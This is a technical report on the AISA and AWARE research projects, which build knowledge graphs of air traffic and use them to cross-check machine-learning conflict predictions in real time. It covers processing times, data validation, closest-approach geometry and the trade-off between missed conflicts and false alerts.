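The Aeronautical Information Exchange Model (AIXM) describes infrastructure, such as airspace, navigation points and airports. The Flight Information Exchange Model (FIXM) describes flights, including their planned routes. Both are joint standards of the FAA and EUROCONTROL, the intergovernmental organisation that coordinates European air traffic. Each consists of diagrams in the Unified Modelling Language (UML), which show classes of things, the attributes of each class and the links between classes.

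The AISA graph uses a family of web standards, which Hartmann (2022), in *Schema-Aware RDF-to-Prolog Mapping for the AISA Project*, explains with small examples.

- RDF (Resource Description Framework) is the format for the graph's three-part statements, called triples. A fourth element can name the graph to which a statement belongs.
- RDF Schema defines the vocabulary, for example that flights form a class and cargo flights a subclass of it.
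- SHACL (Shapes Constraint Language) sets conditions for the data, such as how many values a property may have, and of what type or in what range.
- SPARQL is the language for querying and changing the graph.

Schrefl and colleagues wrote a program called the mapper that converts UML diagrams into RDF Schema and SHACL. For example, if a diagram shows that a flight has a flight level, the mapper produces a vocabulary entry for "flight level" and a constraint that the value must be a number. People first choose which classes to convert. The team included classes such as AirspaceVolume from AIXM and FlightRouteInformation from FIXM, but left out DangerousGoods because en-route control does not need it. Omitting it is reasonable for separating aircraft, but a controller dealing with a fire on board would want to know about the cargo.

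The mapper took 12 to 103 seconds for each of three test files, which hardly matters because the conversion happens only once. A more serious limitation is that the diagrams must follow four conventions, but the mapper checks only that no two classes in a model share a name. A diagram that breaks one of the other three conventions could produce a faulty vocabulary without an error message.

### What the exchange models leave out

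The exchange models cover what organisations tell each other about flights and airspace, and controllers know more than that. The researchers interviewed controllers, watched them work and listed the tasks that the system would have to perform, going through this cycle several times. They found gaps in four areas:

- procedures for handling traffic within a sector
- letters of agreement, in which neighbouring centres settle matters such as the level at which flights cross the boundary
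- aircraft performance
- sector capacity and traffic complexity

The models also had no vocabulary for machine-learning modules. For each gap, the team drew a new UML diagram and ran it through the mapper. One new class holds the speeds and the climb and descent rates of an aircraft type, which developers can take from EUROCONTROL's Base of Aircraft Data. The new diagrams added only vocabulary, and in 2022 the team still listed aircraft performance data, weather and letters of agreement among the information to add.

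### Two flights in plain notation

The following table shows how a small part of such a graph might look at 12:05:00. The names are simplified and the values invented. Flight levels are altitudes in hundreds of feet, so level 360 is 36,000 feet.

| Subject | Relation | Object |
|---|---|---|
| AAA101 | is a | Flight |
| AAA101 | has flight level | 360 |
| AAA101 | has cleared level | 360 |
| BBB202 | is a | Flight |
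| BBB202 | has flight level | 380 |
| BBB202 | has cleared level | 380 |
| AAA101_BBB202 | is a | Aircraft pair |
| Prediction 1 | concerns | AAA101_BBB202 |
| Prediction 1 | has class | Situation of interest |
| Prediction 1 | has minimum distance | 4.2 nautical miles |
| Prediction 1 | comes from | Conflict detector, version 1 |

A constraint for this graph could require every flight to have exactly one flight level, a whole number from 0 to 600. If the import program writes "high" instead of 380, or gives BBB202 two levels, validation fails and produces a message that locates the error. Validation does not catch an incorrect level that satisfies the constraint, such as 360 for an aircraft at level 380.

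A rule might state that two flights are vertically separated at this moment if each is at its cleared level and the cleared levels differ by at least 10. A program can then derive from the table that AAA101 and BBB202 are vertically separated. A query combines the two kinds of information: "Find every pair with a predicted distance below 5 nautical miles, and give the cleared levels of both flights." The result is one row containing the pair, their predicted distance of 4.2 nautical miles, and their cleared levels of 360 and 380.

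Each pair of flights has its own node because the prediction concerns both flights together. AISA names the node by joining the two callsigns with an underscore. Schrefl and colleagues did not add relations from the pair to its flights, since a program can split the name and look up each callsign. This saves a few triples but makes the graph fragile. AAA101_BBB202 and BBB202_AAA101 would be different nodes for the same pair, so every program must put the callsigns in the same order. Explicit relations would add two triples per pair, or 380 for the 190 pairs among 20 aircraft, and an ordinary constraint could then check that both flights exist.

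### How predictions and their metadata enter the graph

AISA's three machine-learning modules predicted trajectories, conflicts and traffic complexity. Their outputs entered the graph as dynamic facts, along with aircraft positions and levels. Static facts described each module's training set and measured performance. Hartmann adds that every part of the graph had metadata recording when it was written and by which component. A program could therefore distinguish a predicted position from a measured one and detect that a module had stopped delivering outputs.

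A program can cross-check a prediction against the traffic only if both use the same callsigns and refer to the same moment. To judge whether an input resembles the training data, it also needs statistics about those data. *Artificial Situational Awareness Assessment of a Novel ATC Support System* (Tukarić, Samardžić and colleagues, 2022) describes how AISA compares the conflict detector's inputs with the averages of the detector's training set.

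Wrong metadata can make such a check useless without causing any error. If developers retrain the detector but leave the old statistics in the graph, the program compares new inputs with the wrong training set. A correct performance score can also mislead, as when the conflict detector scored 0.99 on test data but did not perform as well in the prototype. An entry for measured performance should therefore state which data the developers used and whether they tested the module alone or in the complete system.

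Schrefl and colleagues used the same kinds of aeronautical data to train AISA's modules and to fill its graph, so the two were not independent. A misplaced navigation point could affect both.

### One graph for each moment of traffic

The main test data came from ESCAPE Light, EUROCONTROL's real-time simulator. After a practice run, twenty controllers from Skyguide each worked through four scenarios based on real traffic in a Swiss sector. Each scenario contained one difficulty, such as a pilot who did not follow an instruction. The team dropped four of the 80 exercises for technical reasons, leaving 76. The controllers started from identical traffic but handled it differently, so the exercises are more varied than four scenarios alone would provide, although they all represent the same sector.

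The simulator logs each aircraft's position, heading, speed and actual, requested and cleared levels, and the controller's actions. The researchers turned each log into 15 to 58 snapshots, at first by hand, and made each snapshot a separate RDF graph. The snapshots are 5 to 60 seconds apart, and closer together when something was happening. This spacing is easy to choose for a recording, because people already know when the interesting moments occurred. A live system would have to take snapshots at a short, fixed interval, since nobody knows those moments in advance.

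With a new graph each time, nobody has to find and delete old facts. The earlier graphs remain as a history, which Tukarić and colleagues use to track how a value changes. The stored data keeps growing, so they suggest a more compact format for old snapshots.

Some tasks need this history. A program has to compare an aircraft's present level with its previous one to find out whether it is descending towards its cleared level. According to Hartmann, this takes more than one SPARQL query, and the AISA architecture provides Prolog, a logic programming language, for such reasoning. Most of the other programs are in Java. A central control component runs them repeatedly as the data change, according to *KG-Prolog Mapper* (2021), a project report.

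Prolog needs the graph's contents as facts. The simplest translation turns each triple into one fact, which scatters the information about an aircraft over many lines. Hartmann's mapper collects everything about one object in a single fact. In an example with one aircraft and two flights, this reduced 13 facts to three. The grouping also makes the data easier to review, because a reader can quickly see which values a rule has used.

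### Forty-six tasks and how long they take

By the end of the project, the system could perform 46 controller tasks, about four fifths of the total. Most are monitoring tasks, such as checking that an aircraft is at its cleared speed, and a few involve prediction or decisions. Schrefl and colleagues give the total as 58 and CORDIS gives it as 57, but both give 46 as the number automated. Neither explains the difference, though the researchers may have merged or dropped a task after the paper.

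Schrefl and colleagues timed the 46 tasks on an ordinary laptop for one 23-minute exercise with 54 graphs. They report a median of 11.7 seconds per graph, although their individual timings give 11.9. The time rose as more aircraft entered the sector, because most tasks apply to every aircraft.

| Snapshot | Processing time | Time until the next snapshot |
|---|---|---|
| 11:54:50 | 2.6 s | 10 s |
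| 11:57:00 | 4.8 s | 10 s |
| 12:04:45 | 14.0 s | 15 s |
| 12:09:00 | 19.0 s | 20 s |
| 12:15:30 | 24.3 s | 25 s |

The laptop would have finished every graph in this exercise before the next snapshot, though sometimes by less than a second. But a controller's display refreshes about every 5 seconds. Only 12 of the 54 graphs took less than that, all in the first three minutes, when traffic was light. The slowest took 24.3 seconds. In that time, two aircraft flying towards each other at 480 knots each come 6.5 nautical miles closer, which is more than the separation minimum.

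CORDIS's final summary reports a processing time of about 5 seconds per graph and describes great potential for real-time use. It does not explain how the project measured this time. The improvement could come from a faster computer or better code, but it could also come from quieter traffic, since processing already took less than 5 seconds in the first minutes of the timed exercise. An average of 5 seconds would still not be enough if processing took much longer at the busiest moments, when a controller most needs the result. One remedy would be to cross-check new conflict predictions before doing routine monitoring.

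### Whether the graph itself can be trusted

To meet EASA's draft guidance on symbolic AI, an applicant would need evidence about the graph's content. AISA relied mainly on SHACL constraints, which test the form of a fact but not whether it is true. Tukarić and colleagues acknowledge that the constraints detect only some of the errors made by people or by the import program. They placed AISA on the top level of a published six-level scale of machine awareness, but made that rating conditional solely because these input checks were weak.

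A second layer of checks could compare each value with an independent source or with the previous snapshot. If an aircraft appears to have climbed 2,000 feet in 5 seconds, a rate of 24,000 feet per minute, one of the two levels must be wrong. Such checks would still miss a small, steady error.

Missing facts are harder to notice. In RDF, a missing fact means that nobody has stated it. In Prolog, a query that finds no matching fact returns "false". One of Hartmann's example programs lists Switzerland and Germany as neighbours of Austria. It correctly returns "false" for China, but it would also return "false" for Italy, which does border Austria. An emergency that nobody has entered goes unnoticed in the same way.

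AIXM partly solves this by letting a property hold a reason for a missing value, such as "unknown", in place of the value. A SHACL constraint can then require either a value or a reason, but not both, so that a blank counts as an error. If the cleared level of BBB202 is marked as unknown, a well-written rule will produce no conclusion about the pair. This works for properties that every flight should have, but it doesn't help with entire events that nobody has reported.

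A new snapshot can also contain old information. If a controller clears BBB202 to level 360 by radio and enters the instruction 20 seconds later, several graphs will show the old clearance with a current timestamp. The metadata record when a component wrote a fact, which may be after the fact stopped being true. Safety rules would need the time of the observation and a limit on its age.

Rules can be wrong even when people have read them carefully. The rule in the example accepts 1,000 feet of vertical separation everywhere, but above flight level 410 the minimum is 2,000 feet. AISA's conflict data extended to almost 45,000 feet, so the rule could classify two aircraft as separated when they are not. A reviewer who knows the airspace would probably notice this if the rule's range of validity is written down. Many rules also describe the procedures of one airspace, so a second control centre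 would have to review them all, and the first would have to review them again whenever a letter of agreement changed.

Finally, the facts pass through software that was not designed for this use. AISA stored its graph in Apache Jena Fuseki, a free database server, and used SWI-Prolog, which Hartmann describes as a common tool for building research prototypes. Such general-purpose programs do not normally come with the requirements and trace data that DO-278A calls for. If the database lost a triple under heavy load, the rules would treat it like any other missing fact.

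Comparing independent implementations can expose some of these faults. Hartmann wrote three versions of the Prolog mapper and tested that they gave identical results. But all three read from the same database, so a fault there would affect them equally.

### Earlier graphs of air traffic

NASA and the FAA built a knowledge graph of air traffic before AISA did. Keller described it in 2019 and reported the same two difficulties, the amount of work and the constant change. According to Schrefl and colleagues, AISA went further by adding the knowledge needed for particular controller tasks. They also report better processing times than NASA's and attribute this to leaving out everything the tasks do not use. The comparison is loose because the two systems hold different data and run different queries.

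Egami and colleagues converted AIXM and FIXM into RDF vocabularies in 2020, before AISA did. Schrefl and colleagues concede that Egami's queries ran faster than theirs, but point out that the tests were limited and that the vocabularies covered only what was in the exchange models. A small vocabulary is quick to search and easy to check, but the cross-check may miss errors involving anything it leaves out.

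### AWARE's architecture and the Lakehouse

AWARE needed a larger graph because it also follows the controller's attention and intentions. The project was due to run until November 2026, according to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AWARE*. CORDIS's *Achieving Human-Machine Collaboration with Artificial Situational Awareness* lists a report on a revised architecture that is meant to be easier to maintain and extend, and to monitor and reason faster. *A Cloud-Native Lakehouse Architecture for Using Knowledge Graphs in Aeronautical Information Management* (Ahmad and Schuetz, 2025) describes the graph as the project's common data store. Rules in SPARQL or Datalog derive facts from it, and machine-learning models add predictions. Datalog is a simpler relative of Prolog. Queries in basic Datalog always finish, while a Prolog program can run forever, so Datalog is more attractive for equipment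 that must respond in time.

Ahmad and Schuetz also propose building small graphs on demand instead of keeping one large graph. Their Knowledge Graph Lakehouse stores incoming documents unchanged and indexes them by time, place and topic. When an application requests the facts about one sector on one day, the system finds the relevant documents and builds a graph from them. The graph also includes more general facts that apply to that sector, such as a diversion that covers the whole region. Because the original documents remain in storage, an investigator could later trace a fact to its source.

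In the first tests, the Lakehouse took in about 400 files per second, compared with 70 for a conventional program that built the whole graph. But the Lakehouse ran on a cluster with 56 virtual processors and the conventional program on a machine with eight, so the hardware may explain much of the difference. Ahmad, Schuetz and Bozzato (2026) made a fairer comparison in *Knowledge Graph Lakehouse*, using synthetic data for 256 airports over 60 days.

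| | Whole graph built in advance | Graph built on request |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 7.26 million facts | Only the requested part |
| Peak memory | 46 GB | About 1.4 GB |
| Building time | About 55 minutes | Tens of milliseconds for each combination of time, place and topic |
| Delay before 255 new documents can be used | About 55 minutes | About 18 seconds |

The building time depended on the size of the request and hardly at all on the size of the archive. A graph of one region took about 2 seconds to build whether the archive held 28,590 documents or 324,456. A graph of a whole country took 7.9 seconds. The result in the last row of the table is less impressive than it looks, because the conventional method rebuilt everything to include the new documents. A database that accepts additions one at a time would avoid most of that delay. Ahmad and colleagues also note that a finished graph answers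 queries faster and suits applications that need the whole graph.

The Lakehouse timings cover only graph building, whereas much of AISA's processing time went into running 46 controller tasks on graphs of a single sector. The Lakehouse test documents were infrastructure notices, weather reports and flight plans, with no live aircraft positions. A delay of 18 seconds is acceptable for reporting an airport closure but too long for the level of a descending aircraft. A working system would probably combine slowly changing facts from the Lakehouse with aircraft positions from a direct feed.

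Ahmad and colleagues checked the graphs against an independent database, and all 14 tests passed. This is good evidence that the system selects and combines the right statements, but it does not show that the statements are true. The archive also cannot yet withdraw statements. Corrections are added as new documents, so the old statement stays in the graph alongside the new one. Ahmad and colleagues consider this adequate for aeronautical data that state their own period of validity, and leave retraction to future work. It is a serious gap for cross-checking, because a rule may find the old statement. A constraint that allows an airport only one status at a time would at least reveal the contradiction, but a person or another rule would still have to decide which statement to believe.

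## Checking predictions against the graph in real time

Once a knowledge graph holds current facts about the traffic, a program can check each prediction from a learned module against them while the system runs. According to Johannes Kepler University Linz's *AISA*, the project set out to explore how far reasoning over the graph can expose false machine-learning estimates, and how well the whole system withstands failures. In the design Schrefl and colleagues describe, the modules predict single uncertain events, such as a conflict, and a reasoning program draws conclusions from the state of the whole system. The reasoning program can therefore use facts that the conflict detector does not receive, such as clearances and planned routes.

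### The loop

For each new snapshot of the traffic, a cross-check could treat every pair of aircraft like this:

1. Confirm that the data about both aircraft are recent and complete, and compare the detector's inputs with its training data.
2. Run the detector, which returns a class (situation of interest or not), a minimum distance and the time until the aircraft reach it.
3. Test these outputs against the facts and rules in the graph.
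4. Pass the prediction, flag it or withhold it.
5. Store the prediction and the test results for comparison with the next snapshot.

A prediction that passes appears on the controller's display as usual. A flagged prediction also appears, with a mark and a short reason, such as "both flights holding levels 2,000 feet apart". If the program withholds a prediction, the display shows "no prediction" in its place.

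Flagging an output is usually better than withholding it. A false alarm takes the controller a few seconds to dismiss, but withholding a correct warning may remove the only sign of a conflict. The program should withhold an output only if the output can't be right, or if the input lies outside the conditions for which developers tested the detector.

| Test | Example of a failure | Response | In AISA |
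|---|---|---|---|
| Input against training data | A descent steeper than any in the training set | Withhold and use the straight-line formula | Yes |
| Impossible values | A minimum distance of −2 miles | Withhold | Yes, as a "sanity check" |
| Agreement of the two outputs | A situation of interest with a minimum distance of 12 miles | Flag | Illustration |
| Geometry | 12 miles predicted, 4 miles calculated | Flag | "Basic comparison calculations" |
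| Cleared levels | A conflict between flights holding levels 2,000 feet apart | Flag | Illustration, close to an example from the coordinator |
| Jumps over time | 4 miles, then 12, then 4 again | Flag | Illustration, though AISA stored the history |

The AISA project ran plausibility checks on both the inputs and the outputs of the conflict detector, as Häusler Hermann, Vetter and colleagues (2022) confirm in *Deliverable 5.2*, the project's report on the awareness shared by people and machine. The wording in the last column of the table comes from Tukarić and colleagues. The table's examples and responses, and the thresholds below, are illustrations.

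The checking program can fail too. If it stops while the display keeps showing predictions without marks, those predictions will look as if they had passed. Each prediction should therefore be labeled "unchecked" until its tests have finished.

### Testing the input

AISA's program reported how far each of the detector's inputs deviated from the training average. This is easy to compute and read, but an average can describe the data poorly. If half the training flights headed east (090 degrees) and half headed west (270 degrees), the average heading would be 180 degrees. A southbound flight would then look typical, even though the detector had not been trained on any.

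The opposite error is also possible. Suppose 90% of the training samples come from level flight, 5% from climbs at 2,000 feet per minute and 5% from descents at the same rate. The average vertical speed is zero and the standard deviation is about 630 feet per minute. A program might reject a climb at 2,000 feet per minute as unusual because it is more than three standard deviations from the average, although 5% of the training samples had the same vertical speed. Counting the training samples near the new value would avoid both errors.

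### Testing the output

However the aircraft turn, the minimum distance between them from now on cannot be negative or exceed the present distance. It also cannot be less than the present distance minus the most they could close in the time available. The fastest aircraft in AISA's training data flew at 555 knots, so two aircraft flying toward each other at that speed would close 185 nautical miles in ten minutes. If they are 200 nautical miles apart now, a prediction that they will be 3 nautical miles apart within ten minutes cannot be correct.

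These limits are very loose long before the closest point, but they tighten as the aircraft approach each other. With fifteen seconds to go, even the fastest pair can close only another 4.6 miles. The tighter limits would have helped with AISA's detector, whose errors were largest in the last seconds.

The detector's two outputs can also contradict each other. A situation of interest requires a distance below 10 miles, so if the detector predicts one along with a distance of 12 miles, at least one output is wrong. If it predicts 4 miles but no situation of interest, both outputs may be correct, because the aircraft may be at least 1,000 feet apart vertically. A program needs the aircraft's levels from the graph to check this. AISA's researchers suppressed the warning whenever the two outputs disagreed. Flagging it instead would have kept it on the display.

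The test against cleared levels depends on whether the pilots are following their clearances. A flight descending from level 380 to level 340 passes through level 360, so its cleared level does not rule out a conflict with a flight at 360 until it has levelled off. A pilot may also fly through the cleared level by mistake. The program must therefore check conformance before it uses a clearance as evidence against a warning. *Novel Artificial Situational Awareness System is Comparable with Human Situational Awareness* (Samardžić, Radišić and colleagues, 2022) describes a rule by which AISA classes an aircraft as climbing towards its cleared level if it is not yet there, its previous level was lower and its vertical speed is not zero. As stated, those conditions would also hold for an aircraft that has already climbed past its cleared level, so the system needs a separate rule for that case.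 AISA had an output called "Flight Level bust".

Even a simple conformance rule needs a tolerance. En-route controllers assign speeds as Mach numbers, but the graph stores knots, and the conversion depends on the air temperature. AISA's developers added a buffer so that a conversion error would not count as a failure to follow the assigned speed.

A jump in a prediction between snapshots is suspicious if nothing in the traffic explains it. Suppose the predicted minimum distance for a pair of aircraft is 4.5 miles, then 4.2, then 12.1, then 4.4. If neither aircraft has changed its heading, speed, level or clearance, the third value is probably wrong. A program can test for this as soon as the third value arrives. The test won't detect an error that stays constant or grows slowly.

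### The closest-approach calculation

The test against geometry uses the straight-line formula for two aircraft that keep their present speed and direction. If r is their relative position and v their relative velocity, the square of their distance |r + vt| after a time t is |r|² + 2t(r · v) + t²|v|². This is smallest when its derivative, 2(r · v) + 2t|v|², is zero, which gives

t = −(r · v) / |v|²

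Suppose that one aircraft is 40 nautical miles east and 4 miles north of the other, at the same level, and that they fly towards each other on parallel tracks at 450 knots each. Then r = (40, 4) and v = (−900, 0), and

- r · v = 40 × (−900) + 4 × 0 = −36,000
- |v|² = 810,000
- t = 36,000 / 810,000 = 0.0444 hours, or 160 seconds
- r + vt = (0, 4), a distance of 4 miles

The two aircraft will pass 4 miles apart after 160 seconds, closer than the separation minimum allows. If the detector predicts 12 miles, the program flags the prediction.

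The prediction could still be right. If the eastern aircraft immediately turned right by about 23 degrees, the pair would pass 12 miles apart. The program should therefore look up the planned routes before wording the flag. If the eastern aircraft's route contains such a turn, the detector may have learned from past traffic that aircraft turn there. If both routes are straight, the prediction has no visible support.

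If the relative velocity is reversed, so that v = (900, 0), the formula gives −160 seconds, meaning that the aircraft were closest 160 seconds ago. They are 40.2 miles apart and separating. Even if one turned around, they would fly in the same direction at the same speed and stay about 40 miles apart. A predicted conflict is implausible unless the graph contains a reason to expect much larger changes.

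A program has to replace a negative time with zero, so that it reports the present distance rather than a past one. It also has to cap times at its horizon. An aircraft 8 miles behind another on the same track and 20 knots faster would catch up after 24 minutes, but within a ten-minute horizon the distance falls only to 4.7 miles. This result is sensitive to errors in the speed difference. If the true difference is 10 knots, the distance after ten minutes is 6.3 miles, and if it is 30 knots, the distance is 3 miles.

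Small errors in the direction of relative motion matter more the further apart the aircraft are. A one-degree error changes the calculated passing distance by 0.7 miles when the aircraft are 40 miles apart, and by 2.1 miles when they are 120 miles apart, a distance they cover in eight minutes at a closing speed of 900 knots. Wind and planned turns add to the error.

The program therefore needs a tolerance that grows with the time left until the closest point. For example, it might accept a difference of 1 mile plus another mile for each minute left. When the closest point is 160 seconds away, the tolerance is 3.7 miles, so a prediction of 12 miles fails against a calculated 4. At eight minutes, the tolerance is 9 miles and the same prediction passes.

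The calculation so far covers only horizontal distance. In the example, the aircraft are less than 5 miles apart for 24 seconds, and the vertical distance has to be checked for all of that time. Suppose they are 1,200 feet apart vertically at the closest moment, but one is descending towards the other's level at 2,000 feet per minute. Six seconds later the vertical distance falls below 1,000 feet while the horizontal distance is still only 4.3 miles, so a program that tests only the closest moment would wrongly report the pair as separated.

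AISA's successor, AWARE, uses a combined measure to choose the moment. Pérez-Castán and colleagues add the horizontal distance in miles to the vertical distance in feet multiplied by 5/1,000, so that 1,000 feet counts as much as 5 miles. Without this scaling, an aircraft 500 feet directly above another would be at a distance of 0.08 miles, and vertical distances would hardly count. The combined measure alone still does not identify every conflict. A pair 5.5 miles apart at the same level scores 5.5 and is not in conflict. If, half a minute later, one aircraft has climbed 900 feet and the horizontal distance has fallen to 4 miles, the score rises to 8.5 even though the pair has lost both kinds of separation. A program should test the separation minima at every moment of the predicted trajectories and use the score only to rank the results.

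Control centres have long used geometric checks. The American Conflict Alert function projects the current motion of each pair of aircraft forward. According to AVweb's *Inside Conflict Alert*, its thresholds away from airports are typically 1.2 miles and 400 feet. The projection can miss aircraft that have recently turned or changed vertical speed, so a second test uses only current positions and in most cases gives an alert as soon as two aircraft are within 5 miles and 300 feet of each other. A cross-check uses the same kind of projection, so it needs a similar backup.

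### What AISA found

The researchers tested the detector after the simulator sessions by running the recorded traffic through the system. Häusler Hermann and colleagues report an accuracy of 70%. Some predictions were inaccurate, and some were inconsistent with each other. The system missed conflicts and reported conflicts that were not there.

They describe the plausibility checks as successful, but their summary does not give the share of wrong predictions that the checks caught. "Successful" could mean that the checks exposed faulty predictions, or only that they ran as intended. Radišić told CORDIS that the system reacted to outputs that did not reflect reality, which controllers were at times unable to do. This supports the first meaning and is evidence that a graph can expose some errors, but it does not show how many errors a graph would expose in daily use or how many correct predictions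 it would reject.

Samardžić and colleagues studied 20 randomly selected exercises in more detail and counted how often the system failed to recognise something it should have.

| What the system had to recognise | Occurrences | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from a clearance or route | 458 | 0 |
| Aircraft due for transfer to the next sector | 307 | 0 |
| Aircraft that had made its first call | 533 | 0 |
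| Restricted airspace on a route, or newly free for use | 120 | 0 |
| Conflict | 78 | 10 |

All ten failures involved conflicts, the only one of the five categories that depended on the conflict detector. The researchers attribute them to the detector's accuracy, not to the rules. The rules did very well, which matters for cross-checking because a test against cleared levels depends on reliably telling whether a flight is following its clearance. However, the facts came from simulator logs, which are presumably cleaner than live surveillance data, and the exercises repeated only four scenarios.

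The ten failures also show how little the cross-check changed the system's answers. The conflict task passed on the detector's prediction after removing pairs of no interest to the controller, such as those with a predicted distance of 25 miles. It could report that the detector was behaving oddly, and AISA's tasks tracked how correct the detector's predictions were over time, but it did not replace a wrong distance with a calculated one. If the detector predicted 25 miles for a pair on course for a conflict, this filter would have removed the pair from view.

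Radišić also said that there were no lapses in situational awareness. That fits the results only if one counts the detector's errors separately from the rest of the system, as Samardžić and colleagues do when they judge the rules. A missed conflict is a failure for someone relying on the output, whichever component caused it.

### From 99% to 70%

The detector had scored 0.99 on its offline test data. Several differences between the two tests may have contributed to the drop, and the published accounts do not separate their effects.

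The two figures probably do not measure the same thing. If the prototype had been tested on the same mix of pairs as the offline data, its 70% accuracy would have been far worse than the 95% achieved by never warning. More likely, the prototype's test contained a much larger share of close encounters, which are harder to classify. A third figure, 87%, is the share of conflicts found (68 of 78) and does not account for false alarms.

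The definition of a correct answer may also have changed. Offline, the correct answer was the distance at which two recorded tracks passed, including any turns that controllers had ordered. Samardžić and colleagues define a conflict as a pair that would lose separation if both aircraft stayed on their planned routes. A detector that has learned to account for controllers' turns may predict a safe distance for such a pair and be wrong by this definition. They also give two versions of the failure rule. In one, the detector fails if it predicts a distance above the separation minima for a pair in conflict. In the other, it fails if the predicted distance is greater than the actual one. Under the second version, predicting 3 miles for a pair that would pass at 2 would count as a failure, even though the detector would correctly warn of a conflict.

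Leakage between the training and test data may also have raised the offline score. The prototype used simulated flights, some of them designed to deviate from instructions, while the training data came from recorded traffic. According to CORDIS, the developers had only partially integrated the modules, so errors in passing data between components are possible.

The SESAR Joint Undertaking published a more favourable account. It reported that, with a large enough training set, the models predicted all the serious conflicts and nearly all those within 10 miles in an experimental test. This probably refers to the offline tests, since the prototype missed conflicts. The result suggests that more data might help, but the detector had already learned from well over a million samples, so the kind of data may matter more than the amount.

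Developers could find the cause by changing one thing at a time. They could test the same trained model on recorded traffic from another month, then on simulated traffic in which no controller intervenes, then on the full exercises. A final test through the graph would show any errors in the connection. If accuracy fell mainly at the second step, for example, the simulator's traffic would be the likely cause.

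### Bad data in both the module and the check

A check that uses the same surveillance data as the detector will often agree with it only because both share the same errors. In the worked example, if a fault places the eastern aircraft 8 miles too far north, the system has r = (40, 12). The detector predicts a passing distance of about 12 miles and the formula also gives 12, so the program accepts the prediction, even though the aircraft will actually pass 4 miles apart.

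Both programs have computed correctly from a false position, so improving either would not help. Any two channels that share an input have this common-cause problem. A second source of position data could expose the fault, for example if radar positions were compared with those that aircraft broadcast. A sudden sideways jump in the track could also expose it, if the fault began while the system was monitoring the aircraft.

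The graph offers another safeguard, because clearances and flight plans do not come from radar. If an aircraft appears 8 miles from its planned route, AISA should output "Aircraft is not following the 3D trajectory". The program could then flag every prediction that involves this aircraft. It can't distinguish an aircraft that is really off its route from one that only appears to be, but either is a reason for the controller to look. The safeguard is weaker where controllers often let aircraft take shortcuts without entering them in the system. The program will then flag many normal flights, and controllers will learn to ignore the flags.

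The opposite problem occurs when a controller has issued a clearance but not yet entered it, and the program flags a correct prediction. The flag should therefore show the fact that caused it. If it reads "Cleared level 380, entered 40 seconds ago" instead of "prediction doubtful", the controller can notice that the entry is old.

### Conflicts without a warning

The program has to test the detector's "no conflict" predictions as well as its warnings, because otherwise it can never find a conflict that the detector has missed. The "no conflict" predictions are far more numerous. The busiest AISA scenario had 32 aircraft, which form 496 pairs if all are present at once, and only a handful of those pairs will be in conflict.

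The amount of computing is not an obstacle, because the straight-line formula needs only a few multiplications per pair.

It is harder to decide what the program should do when it contradicts a "no conflict" prediction, because the display has no warning to flag. The program has to create one, so it becomes a conflict detector itself, and the safety assessment must treat it as one. Developers must show how many conflicts it finds and how many false alarms it adds. It will also closely resemble a conventional tool. DataScience.aero's *Development of a Conflict Detection System for Air Traffic Control*, for example, describes a program that projects aircraft 10 to 20 minutes ahead in straight lines and reports pairs that will pass within 10 miles and 1,000 feet, the same margins that AISA used for a situation of interest.

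### What the learned module adds

If simple geometry is enough to check the prediction, a critic may ask why anyone needs the learned module. A system that always uses the calculation over the prediction could do without the prediction. AWARE, the successor to AISA, gives this objection some support, since its developers chose a deterministic conflict detector.

One reply is that a check can reject a wrong answer without having the right one. Someone who can't predict tomorrow's temperature can still reject a forecast of 80 degrees Celsius. Physical limits may allow any distance between 0 and 40 miles, and the detector can be useful by predicting the right value within that range. But such a check will find only gross errors, so it would accept a prediction of 12 miles even if the aircraft passed at 4.

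The best argument for a learned detector is that it may do better than straight-line geometry eight or ten minutes ahead. The module might add most at that range, but the check is also weakest there. The check is strongest in the last few minutes, when the module adds least.

Facts about intentions can narrow this gap. If the graph contains both planned routes and cleared levels, a program can calculate the passing distance along those routes instead of along straight lines and use a smaller tolerance. Any difference between the prediction and the plan then needs an explanation. The detector contributes only what the plan leaves out, such as the effect of wind or the habits of local traffic. To judge whether this contribution is large enough to justify the effort of certification, developers can compare the errors of the detector and the route calculation on the same recorded pairs, separately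 for each minute before the closest point. If the detector is no better at any of these times, they should leave it out.

A more promising design uses a learned module to predict where each aircraft will be, then finds the conflicts with ordinary geometry. Simple formulas predict paths badly, but they are enough to calculate the distance between two known positions. The controllers whom Pérez-Castán and colleagues interviewed for AWARE complained that predicted trajectories often differ from actual flight because of wind and speed restrictions, and said they correct for this mentally using radar speeds.

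Trajectory predictions are also easier to check. The graph can reject a climb that is too steep for the aircraft type. A program can also compare each prediction of a position one minute ahead with the surveillance data a minute later and keep a running error for each aircraft, so evidence accumulates quickly. Conflict predictions are much harder to test this way because controllers usually prevent the predicted conflict. These checks do not remove the common-cause problem, and a good record over the last ten minutes is weak evidence of how well the module will predict an unexpected turn.

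### How good the check must be

Whether a cross-check helps depends on its coverage, which is the share of wrong predictions it catches, and its false-rejection rate, which is the share of correct predictions it rejects. Suppose 100 of 10,000 pairs are in conflict. The detector finds 90 of the conflicts, misses 10, and gives 198 false warnings, or 2% of the other 9,900 pairs. All the rates in the next table are assumptions.

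| Which predictions the program tests | Coverage | False rejections | Missed conflicts | False alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 10.0 | 198 |
| Warnings only | 50% | 1% | 10.9 | 99 |
| Warnings only | 90% | 1% | 10.9 | 20 |
| Warnings only | 90% | 10% | 19.0 | 20 |
| All predictions | 50% | 1% | 5.9 | 196 |
| All predictions | 90% | 1% | 1.9 | 117 |
| All predictions | 90% | 5% | 5.5 | 505 |

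In the "warnings only" rows, the program withholds every warning that it rejects. This removes most false alerts but always increases missed conflicts, because the program sometimes rejects a correct warning. A false-rejection rate of 10% almost doubles the misses. If the program flagged the rejected warnings instead, the misses would stay at 10, and the controller would see all 198 false alerts, most of them marked as doubtful.

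In the "all predictions" rows, the program also raises an alert when it rejects a "no conflict" prediction. This is the only arrangement that reduces missed conflicts, but it adds a false alert whenever the program mistakenly rejects one of the detector's 9,702 correct "no conflict" predictions. Rejecting 1% of them adds 97 false alerts and rejecting 5% adds 485, so a false-rejection rate that sounds low can make the system unusable.

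The table assumes that the program catches missed conflicts and false warnings equally well, and that its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Bad surveillance data would violate the second assumption. If false positions caused five of the detector's 10 misses and made the program overlook the same conflicts, and the program caught 90% of the other five, 5.5 missed conflicts would remain, not counting any correct warnings it rejected.

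It is not obvious which row would be good enough. This has been uncertain even for conventional tools, and an FAA technical note on the conflict probe in the American en-route system examined whether a valid criterion for acceptable accuracy existed. For a new module, the limit on missed conflicts should come from the safety assessment, and the limit on false alerts from trials with controllers.

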